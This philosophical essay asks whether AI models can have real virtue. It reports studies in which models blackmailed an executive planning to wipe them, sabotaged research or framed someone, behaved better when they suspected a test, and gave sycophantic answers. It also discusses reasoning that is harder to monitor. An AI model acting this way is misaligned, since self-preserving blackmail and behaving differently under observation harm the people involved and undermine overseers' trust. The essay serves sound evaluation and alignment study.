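Confucius says that the gentleman is not a vessel (*Analects* 2.12). *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024) explains why this leads many Confucian scholars to think a virtuous Confucian machine is a contradiction in terms. The philosopher Roger Ames defines a person by roles and relationships. On this view, people develop *ren* (goodness) by living as somebody's daughter, pupil or friend, and a program has no such life. Sor-hoon Tan similarly objects that AI lacks real relationships with people.

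The saying about vessels is weaker support for this than it looks. Commentators traditionally took it to mean that a vessel has only one use, which is hardly true of a general-purpose assistant. Also, when Zigong asks what Confucius thinks of him, Confucius calls him a vessel, but a precious one used in sacrifices (5.4).

Seok replies that the larger objection assumes an AI follows fixed, top-down rules. A system that learns from its dealings with people could take on the role of adviser or companion and acquire the dispositions that go with it. However, Seok acknowledges that current systems respond to users in a generic and anonymous way.

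This answers part of the objection. An adviser's role carries duties that an assistant can follow. Confucius, for example, told Zilu that in serving a lord he should not deceive him but oppose him openly (14.22). But human roles also shape people because both sides can lose something. A minister who contradicts his ruler may lose his post, whereas an assistant may not remember a user who leaves. Longer memory would make the relationship more like a human one, but the assistant would also learn what each user likes to hear.

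The Confucian doubt is therefore strong for *ren*, which grows out of caring for particular people. It is weaker for the virtue in *Analects* 2.17, recognising what one does and doesn't know. People usually learn that from others too, but having it doesn't depend on being part of a family.

### How far does trained character carry?

Aristotle's requirement of a firm state is the easiest part of his test to check by experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted them to do wrong. In one, an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

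| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

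In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always did the right thing, and the main difference was how much it explained why. This is good evidence that reasons help. But the reasons were explanations written for a reader, and the experiment can't show that the trained models acted *because of* them.

In the last row, practice in advising other people changed what the model itself did, which would probably have surprised Aristotle. He compares people who talk about virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing they are told (1105b12–18). A model produces text both when it advises and when it acts, so the gap between talking and doing may be smaller than in a person.

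Training on situations similar to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits of other behaviour, so the test results made it look more effective than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. By Aristotle's standard, Sonnet 4.5 had learned some good acts without the firm disposition that virtue requires.

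Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the models were partly playing a role. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a change of name wouldn't make an honest person less honest. Models trained on Anthropic's constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5.

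Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the improvement carried over to new situations. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through further training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two scored about equally on most tests, and on one the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. When all three acted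 as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

It isn't clear why the two companies' results differ. Anthropic's stories gave reasons, but OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so giving reasons alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI deliberately left out later safety training, which may be needed to make the lesson last. The companies also used different documents and models.

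Anthropic's own researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some methods can generalise well even if most don't.

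Blackmail and sabotage are also only loosely related to intellectual virtue. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more relevant, because its ten targets included deception and sycophancy. AI agents devised the training methods, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but a benchmark for deception covers only the kinds of deception its makers thought of.

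An assistant can be firm in its values without behaving identically everywhere. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to see how the values Claude expresses vary, for example between emotional warmth and rigour. A warmer tone in one language may suit the people who speak it, but checking a drug dose less carefully in that language would be a fault.

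### Behaving well when nobody is watching

The Confucian *Great Learning* says that the small man does all sorts of wrong when alone, then hides it and shows his good side when he sees a gentleman. The gentleman therefore watches himself when alone. A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test would be like the small man.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, reports evidence of this from Jack Lindsey's team. In one evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment. When the researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the score rose to 8 per cent.

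This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion, though the score also stayed low without it. Altering a model's internal activity can disturb other things too, so the effect should be compared with that of random changes of the same size. The model may have learned to be cautious in test-like situations, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car without planning to deceive anyone, so the result does not show that it was scheming to look good.

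A model's written reasoning may not show which explanation is correct. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods could eventually provide evidence about whether a model meets Aristotle's second condition, choosing an act for its own sake, which behaviour alone can't settle.

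### Does the difference matter to a user?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide people there as well as a man who knows it (97a–b). Similarly, if someone asks an assistant for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the right answer, it makes no difference to her whether the assistant loves truth.

Socrates then compares correct opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. A person ties down an opinion by working out why it is true (97e–98a). Likewise, the difference between real and imitation virtue matters to a user when something might make the model stop behaving well.

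An assistant that deceives users in 0.3 per cent of difficult situations still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. With people, we also rely on judgements of character, so we expect someone who returns a lost wallet to be honest about other things. The forum post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* doubts that this works for models, because a heavily trained character may not resemble a person who acquired the same traits through human learning. Testing an assistant in each important kind of situation is therefore safer than relying on its general good character.

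Pressure from users is another such case. An assistant that gives correct answers but abandons them when somebody objects is reliable only for the users who need it least, those who already agree with it.

Ordinary tests can also hide a conflict between pleasing people and telling the truth. Suppose the pleasing answer is also the true one in 980 of 1,000 questions. An assistant that always pleases will get 980 right, while one that aims at the truth but is right only 97 per cent of the time will get 970. On the other 20 questions, the first assistant will get none right and the second about 19. A developer who looked only at the total would choose the first assistant, the village worthy.

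A better test would create the conflict on purpose. Suppose an assistant has told a man that he can afford a mortgage, and he has thanked it warmly. While drafting a letter to his bank, the assistant finds a figure showing that it used the wrong interest rate. He would be happier not to hear about it. Even if nobody can say whether the assistant loves the truth, telling him at once gives him the information he needs before he signs.
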